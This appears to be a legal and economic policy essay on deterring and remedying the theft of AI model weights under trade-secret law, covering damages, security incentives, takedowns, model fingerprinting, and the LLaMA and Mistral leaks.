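Doubling the award or abolishing exemplary damages would make no difference to the foreign laboratory, because the award would still exceed the assets the developer can reach. If the developer could reach ten times as much, the laboratory's expected payment would rise tenfold to $40 million, which is still small compared with a saving of $500 million.

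The multiplier matters a great deal for a company that can pay in full. If the company only had to return the costs it had avoided, stealing would be worthwhile whenever it might get away with it. If the award is three times those costs, stealing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a judgment is above one in three. At 20 per cent, the domestic rival in the table still expects to come out $200 million ahead. Congress could change that by allowing larger exemplary damages, but raising the chance of a judgment to 40 per cent under the present rules would increase the expected payment as much as doubling the total award.

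Delay favours the thief. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a dollar paid in eight years costs him the equivalent of 47 cents today. Courts can add interest, as they did for Motorola, but the thief can use the model immediately.

### Can the law put more assets within reach?

Congress has little control over where a foreign laboratory keeps its money. A plaintiff who wins in an American court can ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, but that court may refuse. Japan's Supreme Court, for example, has refused to enforce the punitive part of an American award. A higher damages multiplier would increase the part of the award that is hardest to collect abroad.

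Congress could let developers collect from property that the government freezes under PAIPA. It passed a similar law in 2002 for people with judgments against terrorists. The developer would still need a judgment, and the laboratory would have to own property in the United States that officials could freeze. The president might also object, because he could no longer offer to release the property as part of a deal.

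A company may also pay if it wants something from an American court or prosecutor. One that hopes to reduce a criminal penalty has a reason to pay its victim, and Hytera's plea and civil payments came close together. This works only if the company is willing to appear in court, usually because it wants to keep doing business in the United States or with people who care about its reputation there.

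### Who should fear a large award?

American rivals have the most to fear because a court can seize their property and order their staff to testify. *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret* (Gatto, 2026) lists several very large awards between American companies. In one case, a California jury awarded the fuel company Propel Fuels $604.9 million against Phillips 66, and the judge added $195 million in exemplary damages. The exemplary damages were only about a third of the compensation, so raising the legal maximum for them might not have changed the amount. A Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion, but the state's Supreme Court has ordered a new trial.

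An American AI company does not automatically owe damages when a new employee brings stolen files. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI was responsible for secrets its new recruits had allegedly taken, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or used the secrets. The judge allowed xAI to file a revised complaint. Companies therefore have a strong reason to tell recruits not to bring anything from their old employer, and to keep a record of doing so. If companies hold to that rule, an engineer with a stolen model will struggle to find an American buyer.

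For the engineer, a very large award is hardly worse than a moderate one. If he has $3 million in savings and shares, an award of $3 million could take all of it, and he has little more to lose from an award of $1.5 billion. A foreign intelligence service has even less to fear, because foreign governments are generally immune from such lawsuits.

Whether an American judgment can be collected from a foreign company depends on where the company earns and keeps its money. A laboratory that earns its money in China and keeps it there could ignore the judgment almost completely. A company with customers and bank accounts in many countries could find that harder. Shao reports in *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* that Hytera says it is expanding in Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. Motorola could try to collect in each new market, if the local courts will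 help.

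## Does legal protection make companies spend less on security?

Stronger legal remedies might change the behavior of developers as well as thieves. A company that expects the courts to deter thieves, or to make them pay damages, has less reason to buy expensive protection. Two well-known accounts of trade-secret law count this as one of the law's advantages.

### The roof that DuPont did not have to build

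In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. Two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over the site and took 16 photographs for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said a skilled person could work out the process from the pictures. When DuPont sued, the Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no law and betrayed nobody's confidence.

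In *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, deciding only that DuPont had a valid claim if it could prove its allegations. The judges thought a roof over the unfinished plant would have been an enormous expense to prevent "a school boy's trick". They accepted that a company might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but wrote that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement".

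Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, looked for the economic logic behind such rulings. In their model, a company tries to minimise its expected losses and its spending on prevention taken together. If theft is the only danger, the total is

*p*(*x*) × *L* + *x*

Here *x* is what the company spends on preventing theft, *p*(*x*) is the chance of theft at that level of spending, and *L* is the loss from a theft. The company keeps spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. A law that deters some thieves lowers *p*, and Friedman and colleagues assume that extra security then reduces *p* by less, so the company buys less of it. They found the DuPont ruling sensible because without it companies would spend too much on roofs, and their rivals would keep paying for aeroplanes and pilots. They also expect a law against theft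 to make companies spend more on preventing accidental leaks, because a secret that thieves are less likely to take is more worth protecting from accidents.

*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley 2008) argues that companies in some industries would overspend on secrecy if the law did not protect their secrets. They would have to pay for walls and guards around every secret, whereas they pay for a lawsuit only when someone takes a secret. Too much secrecy also keeps information from suppliers and new employees who could improve on it. Lemley's evidence includes Robert Sherwood's study of Mexico and Brazil, where firms could not rely on the courts. Some avoided outside contractors, built walls, hired armed guards or chose relatives over strangers who would have done the job better.

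That evidence compares some legal protection with very little. It is a weaker guide to how an American developer, which already has legal protection, would respond if Congress raised a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20.

### When a theft endangers other people

The spying in Texas threatened hardly anyone except DuPont. A rival that learned the process would have made more methanol, and customers might have paid less for it. For this reason, Friedman and colleagues point out, an owner's loss is not necessarily a loss to society. Stolen weights could lower prices too, but thieves could also use them for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons. The victims would have had no say in how well the developer protected the weights.

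Some precautions that these scholars considered wasteful look sensible for protecting model weights. Friedman and colleagues worried that employers would divide work among more people so that each knew less, which resembles what security specialists now recommend. Lemley's example of extraordinary spending on secrecy is a company in China that installed fingerprint scanners, limited internet access and filtered outgoing email, measures that few people would call excessive at a frontier AI developer today.

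Lemley allows for an exception when one fence protects many secrets at once, since the fence may then cost less than going to court. He thought this saving less likely when the owner has to share the secrets with outsiders. The exception fits model weights fairly well, because one secure data centre can hold several models and developers seldom need to give customers the weights of a closed model.

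Suppose a security measure costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves an average of $50 million a year, so the developer buys it. But if the developer expects to recover 30 per cent of its loss in court, a theft would cost it only $700 million. The measure would then save an average of $35 million a year, less than it costs, and the developer would not buy it.

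If a theft would cost society as a whole $5 billion, the measure is worth $250 million a year. Going without it saves the developer $5 million a year but leaves society $210 million a year worse off.

In this example, however, abolishing the right to sue would eliminate very little of the underspending. Even a developer that expected to recover nothing would refuse to pay more than $50 million for a measure worth $250 million to society. The prospect of damages changes its decision only if the measure costs between $35 million and $50 million.

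A developer's own loss could also be well below $1 billion. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) found that trade-secret crimes had only a small effect on the performance of listed companies that federal prosecutors had named as victims. A single theft can still be devastating, as Sinovel's theft from American Superconductor shows. But if investors usually react little to a theft, executives are under less pressure to pay for security.

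Unlike damages, prison sentences bring the developer little or no money, so they should reduce its security spending only if it expects them to prevent thefts. Suppose a new law cut the chance of theft from 10 to 6 per cent without the security measure, and from 5 to 3 per cent with it. The measure would then save the developer $30 million, less than it costs, so the developer would stop paying for it. The chance of theft would rise from 5 to 6 per cent. A law that deterred thieves could therefore leave the weights slightly less safe. But the research on deterrence suggests that a higher maximum sentence alone would prevent few thefts, so a well-informed developer would have no reason to cut its security in response.

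### How much would a developer expect to recover?

A 30 per cent recovery is far too optimistic for most of the likely thieves. In the earlier illustration of damages, a foreign laboratory expected to pay $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of a $1 billion loss. At that rate, the security measure would save the developer $49.8 million instead of $50 million, and the developer would still buy it. Most engineers could not pay much either, and a foreign intelligence service would pay nothing.

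The domestic rival in the same illustration expected to pay $300 million, which is 30 per cent of the loss. If the developer could recover that much from rivals and nothing from anyone else, it would drop the measure only if it thought more than two-thirds of the likely thieves were such rivals. So high a share is hard to believe, since large American companies have good reasons to refuse stolen weights. Damages are therefore unlikely to make developers much less careful.

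Remedies that protect a developer's sales might have a bigger effect. If court orders and sanctions kept a stolen model away from the developer's customers, they could reduce the developer's loss by 30 per cent even if it never collected any money. The developer would then have the same reason to skip the measure, even though a foreign military could go on using the weights.

### How much security do courts require?

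Defenders of stronger remedies can also reply that the law gives developers a reason to maintain security, since a developer that fails to take reasonable measures could lose its right to sue. The strength of this reply depends on what courts accept as reasonable. Lemley summarizes the law as requiring owners to take only some precautions, not completely effective ones.

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), another decision that WIPO reproduces, suggests that companies can have rather loose security and still be legally protected. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and kept its drawings of spare parts in a vault. Its 200 engineers had to show identification, sign the drawings out and promise to keep them confidential, but they could make copies. Rockwell also gave copies to the machine shops that made the parts. The shops had to sign confidentiality agreements, but Rockwell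 did not enforce its rule that they return the drawings, and it let unsuccessful bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault.

A security guard caught a Rockwell employee removing drawings. Rockwell fired him, and he joined a competitor, DEV, whose president had also worked for Rockwell. During the lawsuit, Rockwell found 100 of its drawings at DEV, which said it had obtained them lawfully. The trial judge dismissed Rockwell's case because he considered its precautions inadequate. The appeals court reversed the decision, ruling that a jury could reasonably find Rockwell had done enough.

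Richard Posner, who co-wrote the 1991 article, wrote the opinion. He explained that precautions matter as evidence. An owner who spends money on protecting a secret shows that it has value, and the better the protection, the less likely it is that a competitor got the secret honestly. But precautions also get in the way of work, so "perfect security is not optimum security". A court should ask whether further security would have benefited the owner more than it cost. Posner thought that a judge could decide this without a trial only in an extreme case.

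The conviction of Linwei Ding also suggests that the bar for reasonable security measures is low. To convict him of stealing trade secrets, jurors had to accept that Google had taken such measures, even though it was slow to question him about his uploads.

Posner's test could require more of an AI developer than it did of Rockwell, because weights are worth far more than drawings of spare parts. In the illustrative example, a literal application of the test would require the $40 million measure, because it prevents $50 million of the owner's expected losses. The test would not require a $60 million measure, even though society would gain $250 million from it, because Posner did not count harm to the public. The DuPont judges also said that owners need not guard against undetectable or unpreventable spying. A developer could therefore leave its weights exposed to the most capable states and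 still keep its right to sue an employee who took them.

In practice, courts apply the requirement inconsistently, both across jurisdictions and within them, according to Meade's *Indecision*. A developer therefore can't be sure in advance which measures a judge or jury will expect, and this uncertainty might lead a cautious company to do more than the law requires.

Stronger legal remedies probably encourage one kind of security, good logging, because a developer that wants to sue has to show who took the weights and how. Friedman and colleagues accept that legal and private protection could reinforce each other in theory, though they consider it unlikely. Lichtman's *How the Law Responds to Self-Help* gives the example of burglars, who fear both prison and the householder's alarm. Legal and private protection of weights could work together well when the thief is an employee, because the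 same logs would help the developer notice the theft and help prosecutors prove it.

### What companies did when the law changed

Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, examined the annual filings of 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023 to see how they responded to the 2016 Act. The Act took effect in every state at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Hussinger instead compared industries where companies often mentioned trade secrets before the Act with industries where they rarely did.

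Mentions rose more in the first group. The Act also seems to have led companies to mention trade secrets for the first time, especially manufacturers in industries that spend heavily on research. The two groups had followed similar trends before the Act, which makes the result more convincing. But we can tell little from a mention in a filing about how a company protects its secrets. A company that relies more on secrecy might spend more on security, or it might feel safe enough to spend less.

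In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) used data from 1979 to 1998 to study the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that states adopted at different times. After a state adopted the law, the average pharmaceutical or computer company there spent about 3 per cent more on research and development, but there was no significant change among makers of soap or industrial machinery. If AI developers reacted like computer companies, stronger protection might lead them to produce more secrets worth stealing. Hussinger notes, however, that some legal scholars think the model law narrowed protection, which would make its effects harder to interpret.

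Neither study measured spending on security. Friedman and colleagues suggested in 1991 that researchers compare American companies with those in Japan, Germany and Britain, where trade-secret law was then weaker. A survey of security budgets before and after a change in the law would be a more direct test. Without such a survey, the claim that companies substitute legal protection for security rests mainly on theory and on accounts of companies that could not rely on the courts.

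### Making remedies depend on a security standard

Congress could replace the vague test of reasonable measures with a published standard for weights, perhaps based on RAND's levels. Developers that met it could claim the full range of damages, and others would get less or nothing. The table shows the most that a developer would pay each year, under different rules, for the earlier illustrative security measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent.

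| What the developer expects from the courts | Most it would pay for the measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million |
| 30 per cent of its loss, with or without the measure | $35 million |
| 30 per cent of its loss, but only if it has the measure | $65 million |
| 0.4 per cent of its loss, with or without the measure | $49.8 million |
| 0.4 per cent of its loss, but only if it has the measure | $50.2 million |

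The condition nearly doubles what the developer would pay for the measure when the developer can recover 30 per cent. It has almost no effect when the thief is a foreign laboratory with few assets in reach, because the right the developer would give up is worth very little. In every case, the developer would pay far less than the $250 million that the measure is worth to society.

Making legal protection conditional on a security standard could also help thieves. If the condition applied to criminal cases, an engineer who had copied the weights might escape prison by showing that his employer had failed to install one required control, even though the theft was as dangerous to the public as any other. Congress could avoid this by applying the standard only to exemplary damages, and not to prosecutions, sanctions or court orders against using the weights, but that would further weaken the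 incentive to improve security.

A milder version would presume that a developer had taken reasonable measures if it met the standard. Developers would know which standard to meet and could spend less time defending their security in court. This seems worth doing if someone keeps the standard up to date, but it would mainly help companies that already have good security.

### Requiring security directly

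The alternative is to require a minimum level of security from every developer of sufficiently powerful models, regardless of what it could recover in court. To make a developer buy a $200 million measure that saves it only $50 million, the government would need to threaten an expected penalty of more than $150 million a year, or pay part of the cost. Research on corporate crime gives some support to regular inspections, and American inspectors can visit American developers. A common rule would also ease Anthropic's worry about competing with less careful rivals, at least those in the United States.

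Villasenor warned Congress that such rules could help attackers. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have required AI companies to tell the government how they physically and electronically protected the weights of certain large models. He argued that state-sponsored hackers would immediately have made the resulting database a prime target, and that stealing it would have shown them which defences they had to get past. Hackers have stolen government records before, from the Office of Personnel Management, so his concern is hard to dismiss.

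Villasenor objects to collecting the details in one place, but a security rule does not have to require that. Inspectors could examine a developer's systems on its own premises and report only whether the developer passed. The inspectors would still learn a lot about its defences, so the government would have to vet them about as carefully as the engineers who handle the weights.

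## What the law can do once weights have leaked

A developer whose weights have leaked can still try to stop others from using them. Its chances depend on whether one thief has a private copy, a company sells a service based on the weights, or anyone can download them.

| Remedy | One thief has a private copy | A company sells a service | The file is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency seizure | Useful if the developer knows who has the copy and where | Possible if the company took part in the theft and has servers in the US | Too late |
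| Injunction | Works if the thief obeys | Can stop the service where courts will enforce it | Unlikely once the weights are widely available |
| Claims against third parties | Reach a buyer who knows the origin | Reach the company once it knows or should know | Weak against people who copy late |
| Takedown notices | Nothing to take down | Little use unless a host stores the file | Clear large websites but not file-sharing networks |
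| Pressure on cloud providers | Useful if the thief stores the copy online | Can interrupt the service | Can keep copies off the main clouds |

### One thief with a private copy

In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) lets a judge send federal officers to seize a device without warning the person who has it. The developer must show that an ordinary order would fail because that person would evade it, and that he would hide or destroy the evidence if warned. The developer must also show that he probably obtained the secret by improper means and actually has it. The court keeps the device and holds a hearing within seven days. If the seizure was wrongful or excessive, the developer can owe damages.

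Seizure is a suitable remedy when an insider still has the drive at home. But a thief with a one-gigabit connection can send two terabytes of weights abroad in about four and a half hours, so there may be another copy before a judge reads the application.

An injunction is easier to get. A judge can order the thief to return the weights, delete his copies and not disclose what he took, and can fine or jail him if he disobeys. The judge can also restrict his work for a new employer, as in Xuechen Li's case. But nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A thief who plans to sell the weights secretly has little reason to admit he kept one, and an intelligence officer abroad can ignore the order.

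The developer can still make the stolen copy harder to sell by sending the court order to the companies most likely to be offered the weights. A company that has read the order will struggle to claim later that it did not know the weights were stolen.

### A company that sells access

A company that took no part in the theft still commits misappropriation if it uses the weights when it knows, or should know, that they are stolen. A company that bought the weights innocently can therefore become liable if it keeps using them after the developer sends it convincing evidence of the theft. Sending that evidence in a letter costs almost nothing and is probably the cheapest remedy a developer has.

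If a foreign laboratory ignores both the letter and an American court, the developer can turn to the businesses the laboratory depends on, especially cloud providers. An injunction against the laboratory also binds anyone who knowingly helps the laboratory violate it, so an American provider that received a copy of the injunction would probably cut off the laboratory's service.

Without an injunction, the developer has less power over a provider. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their customers post. It has an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress specified in the DTSA that the DTSA does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. A developer therefore probably can't use the DTSA to sue a website for hosting a stolen file that a user uploaded. It is less clear whether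 section 230 would protect a company that rents out the chips on which a stolen model runs.

A cloud provider might act anyway, since most providers forbid unlawful use in their contracts. The largest providers also invest in frontier developers or sell their models, which gives them a reason to help but also to believe an accusation against a competitor too readily. If a provider cut off a laboratory over a false accusation, the laboratory could lose its customers long before a court heard its side.

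### Proving that the model is stolen

A company accused of running stolen weights will probably say that it trained the model itself. The developer could try to disprove this with a fingerprint, a pattern that identifies a model and any models derived from it.

The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fingerprints that a developer implants by altering the model from intrinsic ones that the model already has. An implanted fingerprint may be a set of secret questions to which only the marked model gives certain unusual answers. The developer can ask a suspected service these questions through an ordinary account. Some other tests examine a model's internal calculations, so a court might have to order the company running the service to provide the model file.

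A fingerprint is useful only if it survives further training, because a company is likely to adapt a stolen model to its own needs. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) warns that such training can overwrite implanted fingerprints. Its method spreads a code across many answers, so the developer can still read the code if training changes some of them. The paper reports that the method worked after further training, and that it identified the model every time after researchers removed some of the model's weights.

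Researchers have also improved intrinsic fingerprints. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some older tests work poorly after a model is modified, while others find strong similarities between unrelated models. The paper compares how the models' calculations unfold, and reports that this reliably separates related models from unrelated ones even after further training. The fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could easily leave a dated copy with a neutral party before any theft. That would answer the objection that the developer invented the fingerprint afterwards.

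*EverTracer* (2025) defines the usual success rate as the share of secret questions that produce the expected answer. Even a rate of 100 per cent does not show how often an innocent model would give the same answers. *iSeal* (2025) partly addresses this by comparing marked models with their unmarked originals on 100 samples, and finds a clear difference. But a court would want results for many models from other companies.

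*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a more demanding test, with 149 models derived from seven base models. One of its measures covers a method's performance only when it wrongly matches no more than 5 per cent of unrelated models. Even that rate is too high for a search across the industry. If investigators tested one stolen model and 100 unrelated ones, a method that always recognised the stolen model but wrongly matched 5 per cent of the others would produce about six matches, five of them false. A fingerprint match is much more convincing when the developer already has another reason to suspect a particular company, such as its hiring of one of the developer's former employees.

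The base models in that test had between 1.1 billion and 14 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to a model with one trillion, which would be about 70 times as large as the biggest one tested. Most of the figures also come from the methods' inventors. No court appears to have relied on such a fingerprint to decide that a company was using stolen weights.

The 149 models include some that researchers made by distillation. If a fingerprint also matches distilled models, a match can't show that the company has the file. Comparing the weights directly would be much stronger evidence, because two separate training runs would not produce the same trillion numbers.

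A match also doesn't show how the company got the weights. It might have taken them from a licensed customer, or downloaded them after someone else made them public.

### When publication ends secrecy

In 1999 the film industry relied on an encryption system called CSS to stop people copying DVDs. On 6 October someone posted DeCSS, a program that bypassed it. In November the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites and internet providers remove the program, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the end of December at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries had carried DeCSS or linked to it. When the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued the website operators, the operators' supporters handed out copies of the program at the courthouse and printed parts of its code on T-shirts.

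The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. He worried that thieves would otherwise publish what they took as widely as possible to destroy the secret. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed, and the California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) because the program had spread so far that there was probably no secret left to protect.

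The judges accepted that a secret can survive publication if the posting is obscure or brief enough that competitors and others who could profit from the information do not generally learn it. But once they do, the judges reasoned, people don't become liable for repeating the information just because they know it has a dubious origin. Otherwise, in a widely publicized case, almost any member of the public could break the law by passing it on.

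The decision concerned a temporary order under California law and rested on limited evidence, so a federal court might treat leaked weights differently. But the federal definition of a trade secret is similar, and the decision's reasoning seems to apply to weights too. Weights posted on an obscure server might still be secret if the developer had them removed within hours and could show that almost nobody had downloaded them. Weights that had been on a popular file-sharing network for a week probably would not be.

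The developer's case against a competitor gets weaker as the weights spread. A company that downloads them in the first hour, knowing they were stolen, may be liable, but it has a much better defence if it waits until everybody has them.

The original thief can't escape liability in the same way. The California judges discussed an earlier case in which a company that had misused a secret could still owe damages after publishing it. The threat of damages should discourage a company from stealing weights and then releasing them to hide what it did. It is less likely to discourage a leaker who is anonymous or has no money.

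### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. The link was to a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. Users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where programmers share code and AI models.

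Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies of its leaked models. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (20 March 2023), a contractor complained to GitHub about one repository, or project page, that the contractor said hosted the models or helped people download them. The contractor added that most or all copies of that page infringed to the same extent, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero asked Meta and an uploader to discuss one removal request in public. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive warned users against uploading the weights.

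These requests probably made people less likely to come across LLaMA by accident, but they could not remove it from the torrents. CyberScoop reported that anyone could easily download it that way, and the files had been circulating for more than two weeks by the date of the GitHub notice. It is difficult to say how much the leak harmed Meta, which chose to publish the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

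Mistral, a French developer, reacted differently when one of its models leaked in January 2024. An anonymous 4chan user posted a link to the files the day they appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. He called the leaked model old, but The Decoder reported that in early tests it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most respects.

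The leaked model's page was still on Hugging Face in December 2024, so Mistral seems not to have insisted on its removal. No lawsuit over the leak appears to have become public. The leaked copy carried a watermark. If a developer marks each customer's copy differently, it can work out which customer to hold responsible for a leak, and customers who know this have a reason to supervise their staff.

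Meta had already shared LLaMA with outside researchers before it leaked, and Mistral had given its model to several customers, so neither leak is a close parallel to the theft of a closed frontier model. No similar leak of a leading developer's private weights appears to have become public since.

### Why takedown notices are on weak ground

Meta based its notice on copyright because American law has a quick removal procedure for copyright and none for trade secrets. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website avoids paying damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when the owner complains. Most large sites therefore remove the material first and handle any dispute later.

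It is doubtful whether anyone owns a copyright in weights. American copyright protects original work by human authors, and a training program sets the weights automatically. A developer can argue that its engineers chose the data, the design and the training method, or that the weights form part of a computer program. The counterargument is that no person chose the individual numbers, and that money and effort alone do not create a copyright. No American court appears to have settled the question. Meta's notice was hedged, claiming "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", although this may have been its contractor's standard wording.

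The doubt about copyright matters when an uploader objects to a takedown. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, as it stood in 2016, GitHub restores the material unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has sued. To keep its weights off GitHub, the developer would therefore have to defend its copyright in court, and losing could weaken every later notice about weights. But an uploader has to give a name and address to object, so an anonymous leaker is unlikely to try.

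Many recipients of legal notices comply. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the Heretic software project removed its modified Llama models in 2026 after Meta complained. Meta had released the original models under a licence, so the dispute did not involve a leak.

A more recent leak shows the limits of takedown notices even for ordinary software. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, but no model weights. Ars Technica reported that Anthropic's notice to GitHub named one repository and nearly 100 copies. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories, including many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose, and later reversed the excess takedowns. Meanwhile a developer used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite the tool in another programming language. heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports the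 creators' claim that the rewrite contains none of Anthropic's files, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that rewritten code stayed available despite the takedowns.

Congress could create a removal procedure for stolen weights that does not depend on copyright. A developer would swear that the file was its secret and supply the file's digital signature, which hosts could use to block exact copies automatically. Identifying modified copies would require a fingerprint test and more care. Given the mistakes over Claude Code, the law should also include a quick appeal and a penalty for false claims. The procedure would not stop torrents, but it could save hours while the weights might still be secret.

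### Which thieves would this deter?

Most of these remedies deter theft by making a stolen copy less valuable. Suppose a company expects to make $400 million by selling access to a stolen model and another $100 million by using it internally. If injunctions and cautious cloud providers would cut those sales by three-quarters, the copy is worth $200 million instead of $500 million. The company would then offer an engineer less for the weights, or might decide the theft isn't worth the risk.

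This works only if the company expects the developer to discover the theft, prove it and act within months, because a model loses its value quickly. Like sanctions, it also works better against a company with foreign customers than against one that sells only in China.

A military or intelligence agency that uses the weights in secret has no sales to lose. The developer may never learn that the agency has them, and without a public service, the developer has nothing to test for a fingerprint and no host or cloud provider to alert.

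The remedies also do little to deter a leaker who wants powerful models to be public. He might have a defence to the ordinary charge of trade-secret theft, because prosecutors would have to prove that he intended the leak to economically benefit the people who run the model for free.

The harm to other people may also continue after the developer wins in court. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove the safety restrictions from open-weight models and run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't easily see what they are doing. The same would be true of leaked weights. A fast takedown might delay people who don't know where else to look, but the leaker has achieved his aim once enough strangers have the file.
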